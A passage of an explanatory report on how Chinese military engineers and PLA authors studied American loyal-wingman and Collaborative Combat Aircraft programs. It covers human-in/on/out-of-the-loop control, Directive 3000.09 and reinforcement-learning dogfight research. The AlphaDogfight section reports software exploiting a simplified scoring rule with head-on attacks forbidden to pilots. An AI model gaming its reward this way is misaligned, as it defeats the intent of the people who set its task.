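# Chinese military analyses of American loyal-wingman and Collaborative Combat Aircraft programs

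## The American programs, the terms of human control and the Chinese journals

Since the early 2000s, engineers in China's defense industry and officers of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party, have published studies of American plans to fly uncrewed combat aircraft alongside crewed fighters. Such an aircraft is usually called a loyal wingman (忠诚僚机) and takes tasks from the crewed fighter's pilot. Crewed-uncrewed teaming (有人/无人协同) is the broader term for crewed and uncrewed aircraft carrying out one mission together. Many sources still call it "manned-unmanned teaming" or MUM-T.

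The largest American program is Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), through which the US Air Force plans to buy large numbers of semi-autonomous jets to work with crewed fighters. Its first two types flew in 2025, and each fired a missile in tests in 2026. Chinese authors have written about the American programs at every stage, so papers from 2018 and 2025 may use the same terms for quite different aircraft.

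### What a loyal wingman does

According to Davis's *Skyborg*, an article in the Air Force's magazine, a wingman can fly ahead of the crewed fighter and extend the reach of its sensors, fire at targets that the pilot designates, or draw enemy missiles away from the pilot. *The Department of Defense's Collaborative Combat Aircraft Program*, by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, adds electronic warfare and dogfighting.

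Flying a wingman ahead of a crewed fighter helps largely because the wingman can use its radar in the fighter's place. A fighter that switches on its radar reveals its position. If the wingman transmits instead, the crewed aircraft can stay silent and receive the radar data over a data link, and its pilot decides what to do. Either aircraft may then fire the missile. If the enemy fires back at the wingman and hits it, the Americans would lose an aircraft with no pilot aboard.

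Cost and fleet size matter as much as tactics. According to CSIS, the American fighter fleet in 2022 was less than half its size in 1990, and the average fighter was about 30 years old. General Mark Kelly, who then led Air Combat Command, said in September 2021 that the fleet would not succeed in plausible scenarios for a war with China in the Taiwan Strait. The Air Force wants cheap uncrewed aircraft so that it can enlarge the fleet without buying a crewed fighter for each aircraft it adds. PLA authors are therefore studying a force that American planners are building with China in mind.

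### From the Loyal Wingman concept to CCA

From 2003 to 2006, the Pentagon's Joint Unmanned Combat Air Systems program tried to develop uncrewed combat jets to strike defended targets. The narrower Loyal Wingman concept took shape in the mid-2010s at the Air Force Research Laboratory, which wanted software that would let an uncrewed aircraft follow a crewed leader and carry out orders. In 2017 the laboratory and Lockheed Martin used a modified F-16 as a stand-in for the uncrewed aircraft. During a practice strike on ground targets, the F-16 replanned its route by itself as threats changed.

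The XQ-58A Valkyrie, built by the American company Kratos, first flew in March 2019. It came out of the laboratory's work on "attritable" aircraft, which are cheap enough that a commander can accept losing some of them. The Valkyrie takes off from a launcher using rockets and lands by parachute, so it needs no runway. For several years, most people who wrote about loyal wingmen had the Valkyrie in mind.

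Skyborg, also from the Air Force Research Laboratory, mainly developed software. According to the trade site Airforce Technology, it aimed to create a modular core of autonomy software that could run on many kinds of low-cost drone. The Air Force made it one of three priority "Vanguard" programs in 2019. In July 2020, Davis reports, the Air Force chose Boeing, General Atomics, Kratos and Northrop Grumman to compete for orders worth up to $400 million. The software first flew in 2021, on a small Kratos jet.

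The dogfight trials were part of Air Combat Evolution (ACE), a program of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA. In August 2020, software from Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five of their simulated dogfights. The simulator gave the software perfect information about its opponent's position, which no pilot has in real combat. DARPA and the Air Force then moved to a real aircraft, the X-62A, a modified F-16 that carried safety pilots. In 2023 it flew against a crewed F-16 at close range. The trials tested manoeuvring, and nobody fired a live weapon.

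CSIS counts Skyborg and ACE among six research projects that prepared the way for CCA, and calculates that CCA would spend more in its first two years than all six combined had spent in ten. CCA is also a "program of record", with its own budget line and a service office responsible for training, doctrine and upkeep, which research projects seldom have. In April 2024 the Air Force chose Anduril and General Atomics to build test aircraft for the first batch, called Increment 1. It bought the autonomy software separately so that it could pair the best aircraft with the best software, even if different companies made them.

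### CCA at the end of 2026

General Atomics' prototype, the YFQ-42A, first flew in August 2025, and Anduril's, the YFQ-44A, followed in October. On June 17, 2026, the Air Force awarded both companies production contracts, four months ahead of schedule, according to Military Times' *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (2026). The production aircraft drop the Y, and since September they have been named Vengeance and Fury. Reporters and the services still use both forms.

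Several totals are in circulation, and they measure different things:

| Figure | What it refers to |
|---|---|
| More than 150 | Combat-capable CCA that the Air Force expects to buy by the end of the decade |
| At least 500 | "Autonomous aircraft" in service by 2032, a goal Air Force Secretary Troy Meink announced in September 2026 |
| About 1,000 | Long-term goal for CCA, first stated in March 2023 |

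The figure of 1,000 began as a planning assumption, which Airforce Technology gives as two CCA for each of 200 new crewed fighters and 300 F-35s. Meink's figure of 500 may include aircraft other than CCA, since Military Times' *Vengeance and Fury* (2026) reports that he spoke of autonomous aircraft in general and mentioned several other uncrewed types in the same speech.

The most frequently repeated cost figure is former Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall's estimate of $25 million to $30 million per aircraft. Goldston notes in *CCA Signals a New Era in AI-Driven Air Combat* that this is roughly a tenth of the original estimate for a crewed sixth-generation fighter. The Air Force has not disclosed the value of the production contracts or how many aircraft each company will build, so there is no public price to compare with Kendall's estimate. For fiscal 2027, the Air Force asked Congress for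 $996.5 million to buy CCA and $1.37 billion to continue developing them. Military Times put the total at $2.37 billion, which excludes a further $150 million for advance purchases. General Atomics was building aircraft at its own financial risk while the government settled the funding, according to Airforce Technology's *USAF receives FQ-42 Vengeance as CCA programme advances*.

The software is less settled than the aircraft. Six companies are in a six-year pool, and the Air Force picked three of them (Anduril, RTX Collins Aerospace and Shield AI) for the first of two six-month rounds of competition. It plans to name one main supplier for Increment 1 by summer 2027. The Autonomy Government Reference Architecture, a set of government-owned interface standards, is supposed to let the Air Force move software from one aircraft to another. For Increment 2, the Air Force initially chose nine companies,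 and Defense Daily's *More Than 20 Companies In The Running For CCA, Increment 2* reported that more than 20 remained eligible.

CCA have only begun to fly with crewed fighters. By September 2026, an FQ-42A had flown in formation with an F-35A and an F-15E, but teaming trials were still to come (Trevithick, 2026, *General Atomics FQ-42A Vengeance CCA Now Flying Together With USAF Fighters*). The first formation of several CCA flew in November, using Shield AI's Hivemind software to practise air combat beyond visual range (Stassis, 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*). The latest step, reported on December 1, was a missile shot from the YFQ-42A's internal weapons bay (Stassis, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*). A Chinese paper from 2024 or 2025 that describes how a pilot and several CCA fight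 together is therefore describing American plans, or earlier experiments with other aircraft.

### In, on and outside the loop

Descriptions of CCA differ on how closely people will control the aircraft. CSIS says that pilots in crewed fighters will command them. Airforce Technology also lists a role as part of a swarm "without direct human supervision". Both may be right, because control has several parts, which writers in English and Chinese classify using the image of a decision loop.

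A human is in the loop (人在环中) when the machine takes a given action only when a person commands it. A human is on the loop (人在环上) when the machine acts within preset instructions while a person supervises and can intervene. A human is outside the loop (人在环外) when the machine carries out the task based on its own interpretation of the commander's intent. English writers more often call this last arrangement "out of the loop."

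The terms describe a single action, but an aircraft performs many at once. Suppose an F-35 pilot leads one wingman toward airspace patrolled by enemy fighters. The pilot tells it to fly 40 kilometres ahead, watch an assigned block of sky and avoid being shot down.

For flying, the human is outside the loop. The software works out height, speed and every turn from a single order, and nobody approves or monitors each movement. For sensing, the human is on the loop. The radar searches by preset rules and the software chooses which contacts to track, but the pilot sees the resulting picture and can redirect the radar or switch it off. For firing, the human is in the loop. When a contact looks hostile, the wingman shows it to the pilot as a proposed target and fires a missile only if the pilot commands it.

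If the enemy jams the data link, the aircraft keeps flying as before. Its radar also keeps searching, but nobody can intervene, so for sensing the human has moved from on the loop to outside it. Whether the aircraft may fire a missile depends on what the designers and commanders decided beforehand. They may have told it to hold fire whenever it loses contact, or they may have allowed it to attack under the last orders it received, in which case the human is outside the loop for firing as well. A claim that CCA "keeps a human in the loop" therefore means little unless the writer specifies the action and the state of the link.

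Weapons release authority is the power to order or permit the firing of a weapon at a particular target. It is separate from the mechanism that fires the weapon. A commander on the ground may hold this authority and pass it to a pilot for one mission or one kind of target. The person who holds it might not be in a cockpit. The Air Force tested portable command posts for CCA in Ohio in August 2026, according to Air Force Materiel Command's list of program milestones.

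American military doctrine also uses the loop vocabulary. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, describes a revision of the joint targeting doctrine that the Pentagon approved in April 2026. The revision describes present systems as "human in the loop", with a human initiating the action, and future systems in which AI initiates it and a human monitors. In the terms above, that is a move from in the loop to on the loop. Asked about the document, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The two statements can both be true, since the official was describing current practice and the doctrine was describing a future change.

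### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American policy on such weapons is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, "Autonomy in Weapon Systems". The department issued it in November 2012 and reissued it on January 25, 2023. Its central requirement is that designers build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" (DoDD 3000.09, 2023).

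The directive does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026), the American mission to the United Nations presented this vagueness as deliberate in a 2016 statement, explaining that the right level of judgment changes with the setting. The phrase also does not require a person to approve every shot. A commander can exercise judgment earlier, when deciding where to send the weapon, for how long and against what. Davis's statement that Air Force policy makes people "always responsible for lethal decision-making" also concerns responsibility, and leaves open how many separate decisions a person must make.

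The Pentagon classifies weapons by category instead of using the loop terms. An autonomous weapon system is one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". An operator-supervised system is an autonomous one that an operator supervises and can stop. A semi-autonomous system attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Just Security roughly equates semi-autonomous with human in the loop, and operator-supervised with human on the loop.

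The American term "semi-autonomous" only loosely matches "in the loop." The Pentagon gives a particular flight of enemy aircraft as one example of a "specific target group." A pilot could select a flight of four fighters and let the wingman choose which to shoot first. Under American policy, the weapon would still count as semi-autonomous. But a Chinese or American engineer who takes "in the loop" to mean a human command for each target would not say that a human was in the loop for that choice.

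The directive requires the services to test a weapon under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete its attack within the time and area the commander intended; otherwise it must break off or ask the operator for input. Operators need controls they can easily understand and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it before fielding. Both groups include the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff.

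A semi-autonomous weapon with no autonomous mode is exempt from this senior review, so a CCA that can fire only at targets the pilot has picked would go through the ordinary acquisition process. A CCA that could also pick its own targets in a second mode would need the review, even if the Air Force meant to use that mode rarely. Operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed platforms against sudden or massed attacks are also exempt, provided that they engage objects and not people. On a plain reading, this exemption could cover a wingman that shoots down missiles aimed at the fighter beside it. The directive does not apply to an unarmed wingman that only carries sensors, but it does apply to one that jams enemy radars, because it also covers non-lethal and non-kinetic force. Autonomous weapons that use only such force, and only against objects, are exempt from the senior review.

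The text therefore sets a procedure for approving autonomous weapons and contains no general ban on them.

The 2023 revision of the Defense Department's directive on autonomy in weapons systems changed little. Garamone (2023) wrote in the department's own news report, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, that the core stayed the same, and the phrase on human judgment dates from 2012. Chinese authors writing before and after the revision were therefore reading much the same rule.

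That may not last, because on June 5, 2026, President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which orders a new version of the directive (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that the update is due within 90 days, with a review every year after that. Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary that a hurried revision might shorten testing or reduce the ability of commanders and operators to exercise judgment. Congress also included a provision on waivers of the directive in the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*, and a Senate committee has since approved further rules, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

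On July 24, Just Security still described the update as pending. The 90-day deadline passed on September 3, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. Either way, the January 2023 text was the latest available to Chinese authors for nearly all the period since its release.

### Who writes the Chinese studies

Authors at PLA academies write a large share of these analyses. They teach officers and do research for the services at institutions such as the Air Force Engineering University in Xi'an, the National University of Defense Technology in Changsha and the Naval Aviation University in Yantai. Other military authors belong to operational or test units, and their bylines often give only a five-digit unit number. Readers can tell from it that the author serves in the PLA, but usually not much more.

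Industry is the other large source. The Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC), the state group that designs and builds most Chinese military aircraft, has design institutes in Shenyang and Chengdu that work on fighters and drones, and an institute in Luoyang that develops air-to-air missiles. The state missile maker China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation runs research and information institutes that follow foreign weapons closely. Civilian universities with strong defense ties, including Beihang University in Beijing and Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, supply many of the papers on control algorithms and simulated air combat.

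An author's employer affects what a reader can learn from the paper. An officer who teaches tactics may know how Chinese pilots train but have no part in choosing aircraft. A designer in Shenyang may know what can be built, but also has an interest in persuading the PLA to pay for it.

### How much authority each outlet carries

The outlets differ in standing even more than the authors do. This is a rough order, with the most authoritative first:

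| Outlet | Publisher | What it is good evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| *Science of Military Strategy* (战略学) | Academy of Military Sciences (2013 edition), National Defense University (2020 edition) | How the PLA teaches its senior officers to think about war |
| *China Military Science* (中国军事科学) | Academy of Military Sciences | Debate among senior officers and military theorists |
| *PLA Daily* (解放军报) | Central Military Commission, the Party's top military body | The official line in editorials, the writer's own view in most signed columns |
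| Technical journals, such as *Acta Aeronautica et Astronautica Sinica* (航空学报), *Aero Weaponry* (航空兵器) and *Tactical Missile Technology* (战术导弹技术) | Learned societies, universities, AVIC and missile institutes | What specialists know about foreign systems and what they propose |
| Popular magazines, such as *Ordnance Knowledge* (兵器知识) and *Aerospace Knowledge* (航空知识) | Societies and commercial publishers | What interested civilians read, often at second hand from American news |

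*Science of Military Strategy*, at the top of the table, is a textbook written by a team of scholars inside an official institution, and it does not have the force of an order. The PLA's binding regulations on operations are secret, including the outline for joint operations that it issued on a trial basis in 2020. The China Aerospace Studies Institute (CASI), a US Air Force research body that studies Chinese military writing, has translated both the 2013 and 2020 editions of the textbook into English, which is one reason foreign analysts cite them so heavily.

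The more authoritative texts also tend to be general. They discuss intelligentized warfare (智能化战争), the PLA's name for warfare shaped by artificial intelligence and autonomous systems, but contain little on how far ahead of a fighter a drone should fly or who should release its missiles. The technical journals cover those details. The most informative sources on American wingmen are therefore mostly the least authoritative on the PLA's views, and research based on open material cannot avoid this limitation.

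A technical survey is not a statement of PLA policy, even when all its authors are military personnel. A typical survey collects American budget papers, company announcements and press reports, arranges them by technology and ends with a page of suggestions for Chinese research. Editors and reviewers judge whether the paper is sound and whether it reveals secrets, but they do not decide what the air force will buy. The suggestions may be requested advice, a bid for funds or just the customary last section. An author's approval of an American practice does not show that the PLA intends to copy it.

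Such papers are stronger evidence when many of them agree. If designers in Shenyang, missile engineers in Luoyang and instructors in Xi'an all recommend the same thing over several years, the idea has at least become common among the people who would carry it out. Showing that it is policy requires other evidence, such as an official regulation, a purchase or a unit that trains with the aircraft.

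Limited access also makes it hard to tell what the papers leave out. Many are open only as abstracts, and CNKI, the main Chinese academic database, cut back foreign users' access to parts of its collection in 2023. Readers can learn a paper's subject and stated main finding from its abstract, but they can't conclude that the paper overlooked something. For example, a paper may discuss weapons release authority at length even if its abstract doesn't mention it.

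Articles from Taiwan need to be kept separate from mainland ones. Taiwan's armed forces publish professional journals in Chinese, and their officers study the same American aircraft, but with the PLA as the opponent. A Chinese search for "loyal wingman" can return both, and automatic conversion between traditional and simplified characters hides the most obvious difference. Vocabulary usually shows where an article comes from. Mainland writers use 导弹 for "missile" and 人工智能 for "artificial intelligence", while Taiwanese writers use 飛彈 and 人工智慧. Taiwanese officers also commonly call the PLA 共軍, "the Communist forces", a term no PLA author would use for his own side.

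## 2003 to 2022: from the first studies to Skyborg

Chinese technical papers on crewed-uncrewed teaming first appeared around 2003, according to CASI. Many of the writers worked in the defense industry and specialised in following the American military. CASI found little corresponding development in China, so the early papers are better evidence of what Chinese analysts knew about American work than of what China was building.

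### American experiments before Skyborg

Chinese engineers still cite an early American experiment from 2004. Researchers from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Boeing installed drone avionics in a T-33 jet trainer and let the officer in the back seat of an F-15 give it orders in ordinary English. Valenti and colleagues described the system in *Implementation of a Manned Vehicle-UAV Mission System* (2004). Software turned each order into a task, such as searching an area, and then calculated a route, using a yes-or-no variable to choose which side of a no-fly zone to pass. It repeated the calculation at short intervals, so it could change the route if a new threat was discovered.

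Most of the other American trials in that decade used Army helicopters. In 2006 the Hunter Standoff Killer Team paired an Apache attack helicopter with a Hunter drone. A system called VUIT-2 brought drone video into the Apache cockpit in 2008, and a 2011 exercise joined Apache and Kiowa helicopters with Gray Eagle and Shadow drones. A NATO standard grades such arrangements by how much of the drone the crew can control:

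| Level | What the crew can do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Receive the drone's data through another station |
| 2 | Receive the data directly from the drone |
| 3 | Also control its sensors or other payload |
| 4 | Also control its flight, except for takeoff and landing |
| 5 | Control everything, including takeoff and landing |

VUIT-2 gave Apache crews level 2 interoperability. By 2013 the Army had a data link that let crews of the newest Apache direct a drone's route and sensors, which is level 4.

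Each step up this scale gives the crew more to do. In a two-person Apache, one crew member can attend to a drone while the other flies, but a pilot alone in a fighter has far less attention to spare. The Loyal Wingman concept of the mid-2010s therefore reduced the pilot's work by having software fly the drone once the pilot had assigned it a task.

CASI lists several Chinese studies of that program. In 2017, two years before the Valkyrie first flew, Jia Gaowei and Hou Zhongxi of the National University of Defense Technology also published a short survey of American teaming research in *National Defense Science & Technology* (国防科技).

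### What the PLA could do with the idea in 2018

Elsa Kania, an American specialist on Chinese military technology, surveyed the PLA's drones for CASI in *The PLA's Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2018). All the services had drones by then and used them mainly for reconnaissance and for support tasks such as relaying communications. Chinese strategists expected later drones to fight, both in swarms and alongside crewed aircraft. In June 2017 the state electronics group CETC had flown a swarm of 119 small fixed-wing drones. But a swarm of small drones does not have to keep up with a fighter or take orders from its pilot, so the flight was little evidence that China could build a loyal wingman.

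PLA drone training was uneven. According to The Strategy Bridge's *The Human Factor in the “Unmanned” Systems of the People's Liberation Army* (2017), one drone battalion had its own simulator room by 2016, and some units were trying out new tactics. It was unclear how far new training regulations and successful methods had spread through the PLA. Airspace rules may also have limited how often some units could fly, perhaps because drones competed with crewed aircraft for airspace.

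In 2018 a Chinese author complained that the PLA lacked operational regulations for uncrewed aircraft. Such regulations tell commanders how to use the aircraft in battle, including who may call for a drone and who is in charge of it when it works with another unit. Without them, a unit could invent a good tactic but had no standard way to fit it into a larger operation. The PLA was thus still working out the basic rules for drones flying by themselves when its officers could already read about the Loyal Wingman, a fairly advanced form of teamwork.

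Some PLA authors in this period applied manned-unmanned teaming to problems that American fighter programs did not address. In *Analysis on manned/unmanned aerial vehicle cooperative operation in antisubmarine warfare* (2018), Xu, Pan and Wu proposed using drones to hunt submarines. They came from the Naval Aviation University in Yantai and the Naval Command College in Nanjing, and Pan was a professor who specialised in naval air operations.

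In Xu and colleagues' scheme, a crewed anti-submarine aircraft carries the long-range sensors and commands the drones. The drones cannot detect anything at long range, but they are stealthy and can carry small submarine-detection devices and precision weapons. They spread out to watch a wide area of sea. By contrast, an American wingman flying ahead of a silent fighter would do much of the fighter's long-range sensing.

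*Analysis on manned/unmanned aerial vehicle cooperative operation in antisubmarine warfare* compares the advantages and difficulties of using manned and unmanned aircraft together, reviews Chinese and foreign research, and sets out five ways for the aircraft to cooperate. From these it derives requirements for mission planning, data links and the aircraft themselves. The abstract concludes that the potential is very great and that the results can guide both drone development and training. This judgment is based on analysis of the task. The navy had yet to design the training, so the paper is a proposal and not a description of PLA practice.

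In April 2020, a year before Skyborg's software first flew, Kania found in *“AI Weapons” in Chinese Military Innovation* that the weapons Chinese developers advertised as "autonomous" (自主) or "intelligentized" (智能化) built on China's existing strengths in drones and missiles. She also warned that their sophistication was hard to evaluate.

### Skyborg's separate software

Skyborg gave Chinese analysts something new to study because the Air Force Research Laboratory developed it as a standalone software product. Engineers usually write flight software for one type of aircraft and tie it closely to that aircraft's sensors and controls. The Skyborg team, with the American contractor Leidos as lead designer, put the decision-making into a separate Autonomy Core System that connected to the rest of the aircraft through open interface standards.

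If a pilot orders a wingman to stay ten kilometres ahead and slightly to the left, the core compares that position with the wingman's own and works out the heading, height and speed needed to reach it. It passes those figures through the standard interface to the aircraft's flight control computer, which moves the control surfaces and adjusts the engine. Another type of drone would have a different flight control computer and different limits on speed and turning. Engineers would have to give the core those limits and check that it stayed within them, but not rewrite the part that works out where to fly.

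If software is tied to one airframe, usually only the airframe's maker can improve that software. A common interface makes it easier for other companies to sell improvements, and the Air Force later relied on the same idea when it bought its CCA software separately from the aircraft.

In 2019 the laboratory asked industry for a system that could avoid terrain, other aircraft and bad weather, and take off and land by itself. It wanted people with little or no pilot training to be able to operate the system, and hoped to have an early usable version by the end of 2023.

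The 2021 flights tested whether the core could move between aircraft:

| Date | Aircraft | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| April 29 | Kratos UTAP-22 Mako | The core flew for 130 minutes in Florida, followed navigation commands and stayed inside set boundaries |
| June 24 | General Atomics MQ-20 Avenger | The core flew a second type of aircraft, from a rival manufacturer, in California |
| October 26 | Two MQ-20 Avengers | The core flew on both aircraft at once |

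The same core flew on two companies' jets within two months, which supported the laboratory's claim that it was portable. The tasks were basic, and the flights showed much less about how a pilot and a wingman would fight together. Chinese surveys later listed Skyborg as a pairing of F-22s and F-35s with several types of drone, which describes the program's purpose better than it describes the 2021 tests.

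In a separate experiment, the Air Force tested a wingman as a communications relay. The F-22 and F-35 have different stealthy data links and cannot exchange data directly. On December 9, 2020, the Air Force flew an XQ-58A Valkyrie with both fighters in Arizona to test equipment that translates between the links. In a photo caption reproduced by DefenseScoop, the Air Force called the data exchange a success. But the communications equipment aboard the Valkyrie lost its connection soon after takeoff, so the test was weaker evidence that a drone can serve as a flying relay than the caption implies.

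The design also required a price low enough to make the aircraft attritable. When the laboratory ordered the Valkyrie in 2016, it wanted each aircraft to cost at most $3 million in orders of up to 99 and $2 million in larger orders. An F-35A cost roughly $80 million in the early 2020s, so the Air Force could in principle buy more than 25 Valkyries for the price of one. Kendall's later estimate for each CCA is about ten times the Valkyrie target. A Chinese author who called American wingmen cheap in 2021 therefore had a much less expensive aircraft in mind than one who called them cheap in 2024.

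### The AlphaDogfight trials

Skyborg's core was supposed to carry out a pilot's orders. In the same period, DARPA ran the AlphaDogfight trials to test whether software could win a dogfight. Eight teams competed, and Heron Systems beat Lockheed Martin in the final in August 2020. Its software then defeated an F-16 pilot 5-0.

Heron trained its software by deep reinforcement learning. The software controls a simulated aircraft and receives a reward for good results, such as getting behind the opponent, and a penalty for bad ones. Over a very large number of simulated fights, it increasingly chooses the actions that have led to rewards. Nobody has to write a rule for each situation, but the software learns to win only the kind of fight that the simulator contains.

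The fight in the simulator was simple. Pope and colleagues, members of the Lockheed Martin team, gave the scoring rule in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air-to-Air Combat* (2021). An aircraft damaged its opponent whenever the opponent was inside a narrow cone, two degrees wide, in front of its nose and between 500 and 3,000 feet away. If *r* is the distance in feet, the damage per second was:

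(3,000 − *r*) / 2,500

An aircraft began with one unit of health, which it would lose in one second of fire from 500 feet or two seconds from 1,750 feet. Fire from 3,000 feet did no damage, so the rule strongly rewarded very close shots. The rule also left out the time bullets take to reach a target, so the software did not need to aim ahead of a moving aircraft, as a pilot with a real gun must.

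Heron's software exploited this well. It often fired as the two aircraft flew straight toward each other, an attack that Air Force rules forbid in training because of the risk of collision. The human pilot had spent his career under those rules. The software could not be killed, so it would keep its distance only if it lost points for colliding.

The simulation also left out most of what a loyal wingman would have to do. Both sides had only guns, and each aircraft fought alone. The software never had to find its opponent by radar or distinguish it from decoys and friendly aircraft. Nobody jammed a data link, and no human commander gave the software a task or changed it partway through. The 5-0 result shows that software could outfly a skilled pilot under those rules, but it provides little evidence of whether the same software could search for targets or cooperate with a crewed fighter.

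### Chinese research on AI air combat

Chinese researchers had already begun similar work. In December 2019, eight months before Heron's win, Yang Qiming and colleagues at Northwestern Polytechnical University published *Maneuver Decision of UAV in Short-Range Air Combat Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained software to manoeuvre a simulated drone in a one-on-one fight. The number of possible situations was too large to learn all at once, so they trained it first against an opponent making simple movements and then against harder ones.

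Piao Haiyin and colleagues, including engineers from AVIC's aircraft design institute in Shenyang, presented *Beyond-Visual-Range Air Combat Tactics Auto-Generation by Reinforcement Learning* in July 2020, a month before the AlphaDogfight final. The paper covers longer-range combat, in which aircraft fire missiles at opponents their pilots cannot see. This is closer than a gun duel to the work the Air Force now plans for CCA.

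The American trials therefore did not start this line of research in China. They may have helped it attract funding and attention, since DARPA had shown a large online audience a machine beating a trained pilot. The dates of these papers cannot establish whether the trials had this effect.

In June 2021 the PLA publicised its own contests between pilots and software. The state-run *Global Times*, citing *PLA Daily*, reported that an air force brigade was using AI as an opponent in simulated air combat. Fang Guoyu, a prize-winning pilot, said he had found the software easy to beat at first, but it learned from each fight and later shot him down using tactics he had used against it. His commander valued it chiefly as a sparring partner that would push pilots to improve.

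The newspaper feature shows that a front-line unit had begun to use an AI opponent in training within a year of Heron's win, so the subject had spread beyond university laboratories. A newspaper feature about training is weak evidence of how good the software was, and an AI opponent that improves by copying pilots is useful for training even if it is unfit to fly a real aircraft.

### How Chinese authors described teaming in 2021 and 2022

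By 2021, Chinese authors had moved from describing particular American trials to setting out general schemes for teaming crewed and uncrewed aircraft. In *Research on the Collaborative Operational Mode and Key Technologies*, Sun, Meng and colleagues (2021) wrote that teaming will surely become an important way of fighting. Their abstract presents an overall architecture for teaming and names three modes: passive centralized, semi-active distributed and resident distributed.

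Engineers use "centralized" and "distributed" to describe where decisions are made. When a fighter leads four drones against an enemy formation under centralized control, the drones send what they detect to the fighter, where the pilot and the mission computer work out a plan and assign each drone its part. Because one computer has all the data, the plan can be well coordinated. But jamming the data links may leave the drones without orders, and losing the fighter may leave the group without a plan.

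Under distributed control, each drone has software that can plan for itself. The pilot might tell the group to stop the enemy from reaching a certain line, and the drones would divide the work among themselves. They need to exchange less data with the fighter, and the group can continue after a loss. But the pilot has less control over what each drone does, and the drones may make poor choices together if they have different information about the situation.

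The labels in Sun and colleagues suggest a progression in which drones take more initiative as control becomes less centralized. American work moved in the same direction, from Army crews steering drones to Skyborg software carrying out tasks. The labels alone do not show who may order a weapon fired.

In 2021, Zhang Xudong, Sun Zhiwei, Wu Lirong and colleagues published an article whose title translates as "Top-level conceptual thinking on future crewed-uncrewed intelligent cooperative combat". Chinese engineers use "top-level" (顶层) for the stage at which designers decide what a system is for and how its parts relate, before they specify any aircraft. In 2022, Zhang Lu, Shao Zhengtu, Weng Chengxiang and colleagues published a ten-page study of how the American military uses crewed-uncrewed teaming and the technologies that teaming depends on. Zhang Lu and Shao also wrote that year about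 Russian teaming and the lessons to draw from it. The United States was the main foreign example, but Russia had also flown its large Okhotnik combat drone with a Su-57 fighter in 2019.

All three groups published in journals run by missile institutes. Sun and colleagues' article appeared in *Aero Weaponry*, published by AVIC's missile institute in Luoyang. Zhang Xudong's appeared in *Unmanned Systems Technology* (无人系统技术) and Zhang Lu's in *Tactical Missile Technology*, both published by an information institute of China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation. Missile engineers have a direct interest in wingmen because these aircraft could carry their missiles and would also be targets for them. The institutes thought the subject worth printing, though the authors may work elsewhere.

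Some Chinese engineers borrowed American methods as well as reporting on American aircraft. In a 2020 paper, Wang Xinyao, Cao Yunfeng and colleagues used DoDAF, the Pentagon's framework for describing complex systems, to model a crewed-uncrewed combat system. DoDAF is a set of standard diagrams that can show, for example, which commander gives orders to which unit or which data pass between two aircraft. Using it leads engineers to ask the questions that American planners ask, such as what information each participant needs and who sends it. It does not mean copying an American aircraft, because the framework is public and engineers can apply it to any country's forces.

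The same literature also uses PLA theoretical terms. *有人/无人机协同作战*, a 2024 survey by Zhang Honghong and colleagues, cites a 2022 article by Li Fei and others on how intelligentization will reshape air combat. The title of Li's article refers to the "winning mechanism" (制胜机理) of crewed-uncrewed teaming. PLA theorists use that term for the underlying reason one side defeats another, for example because it decides faster. Writers who use such terms are fitting teaming into PLA theory, and they use American programs as examples in a larger argument about how war is changing.

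American news could reach a Chinese journal within months. *Manned/unmanned aerial vehicle intelligent cooperation* (2024), a review first submitted in October 2022, cites a July 2023 article from the American website The War Zone about the Marine Corps using Valkyries for electronic warfare alongside F-35s. The review also covers an American drone designed to refuel carrier-based fighters, which first flew in September 2019. The authors clearly used public news to update their work during the 15 months before publication, so their account of a program is likely to be fairly current. It can also repeat the optimism of an American press release.

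The people writing and editing this work may also overlap. A Yang Wei chaired the 2022 editorial board of the Chinese magazine Unmanned Vehicles, and the J-20 fighter's chief designer has the same name. Three board members also share names with writers on the subject: Wang Haifeng, a designer who wrote about combat drones in 2024; Niu Yifeng, who was lead author on a 2019 paper about controlling crewed and uncrewed aircraft together; and Wu Lirong, one of Zhang Xudong's co-authors. If they are the same people, several of the best-known Chinese writers on teaming sat on one board, and similar recommendations in their papers may reflect discussion among colleagues rather than independent conclusions.

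The American program changed again and grew larger while these Chinese papers on Skyborg were going to press. In August 2022, DefenseScoop reported that the Air Force planned to develop "collaborative combat aircraft" in the coming years and was considering many ways to team them with other aircraft.

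## 2023 and 2024: how Chinese analysts described the Collaborative Combat Aircraft program

The US Air Force first said in March 2023 that it was planning for 1,000 CCA, and in April 2024 it chose two companies to build test aircraft. Chinese studies from 2023 mostly treat American teaming as a series of experiments and exercises. By late 2024, two analysts at AVIC were examining CCA as a purchasing program, with its own way of buying, storing and upgrading aircraft.

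### Studies finished before April 2024

Jiang Peng, Wang Rui and colleagues (2023) published a six-page survey of foreign teaming research in *Ordnance Industry Automation* (兵工自动化). Its database record has no abstract, and the subject terms, such as "drone aircraft" and "decision making", give little indication of its argument. The survey came out in March 2023, the same month that the CCA fleet size of 1,000 became public, so Jiang and colleagues must have finished it before they could have seen that figure.

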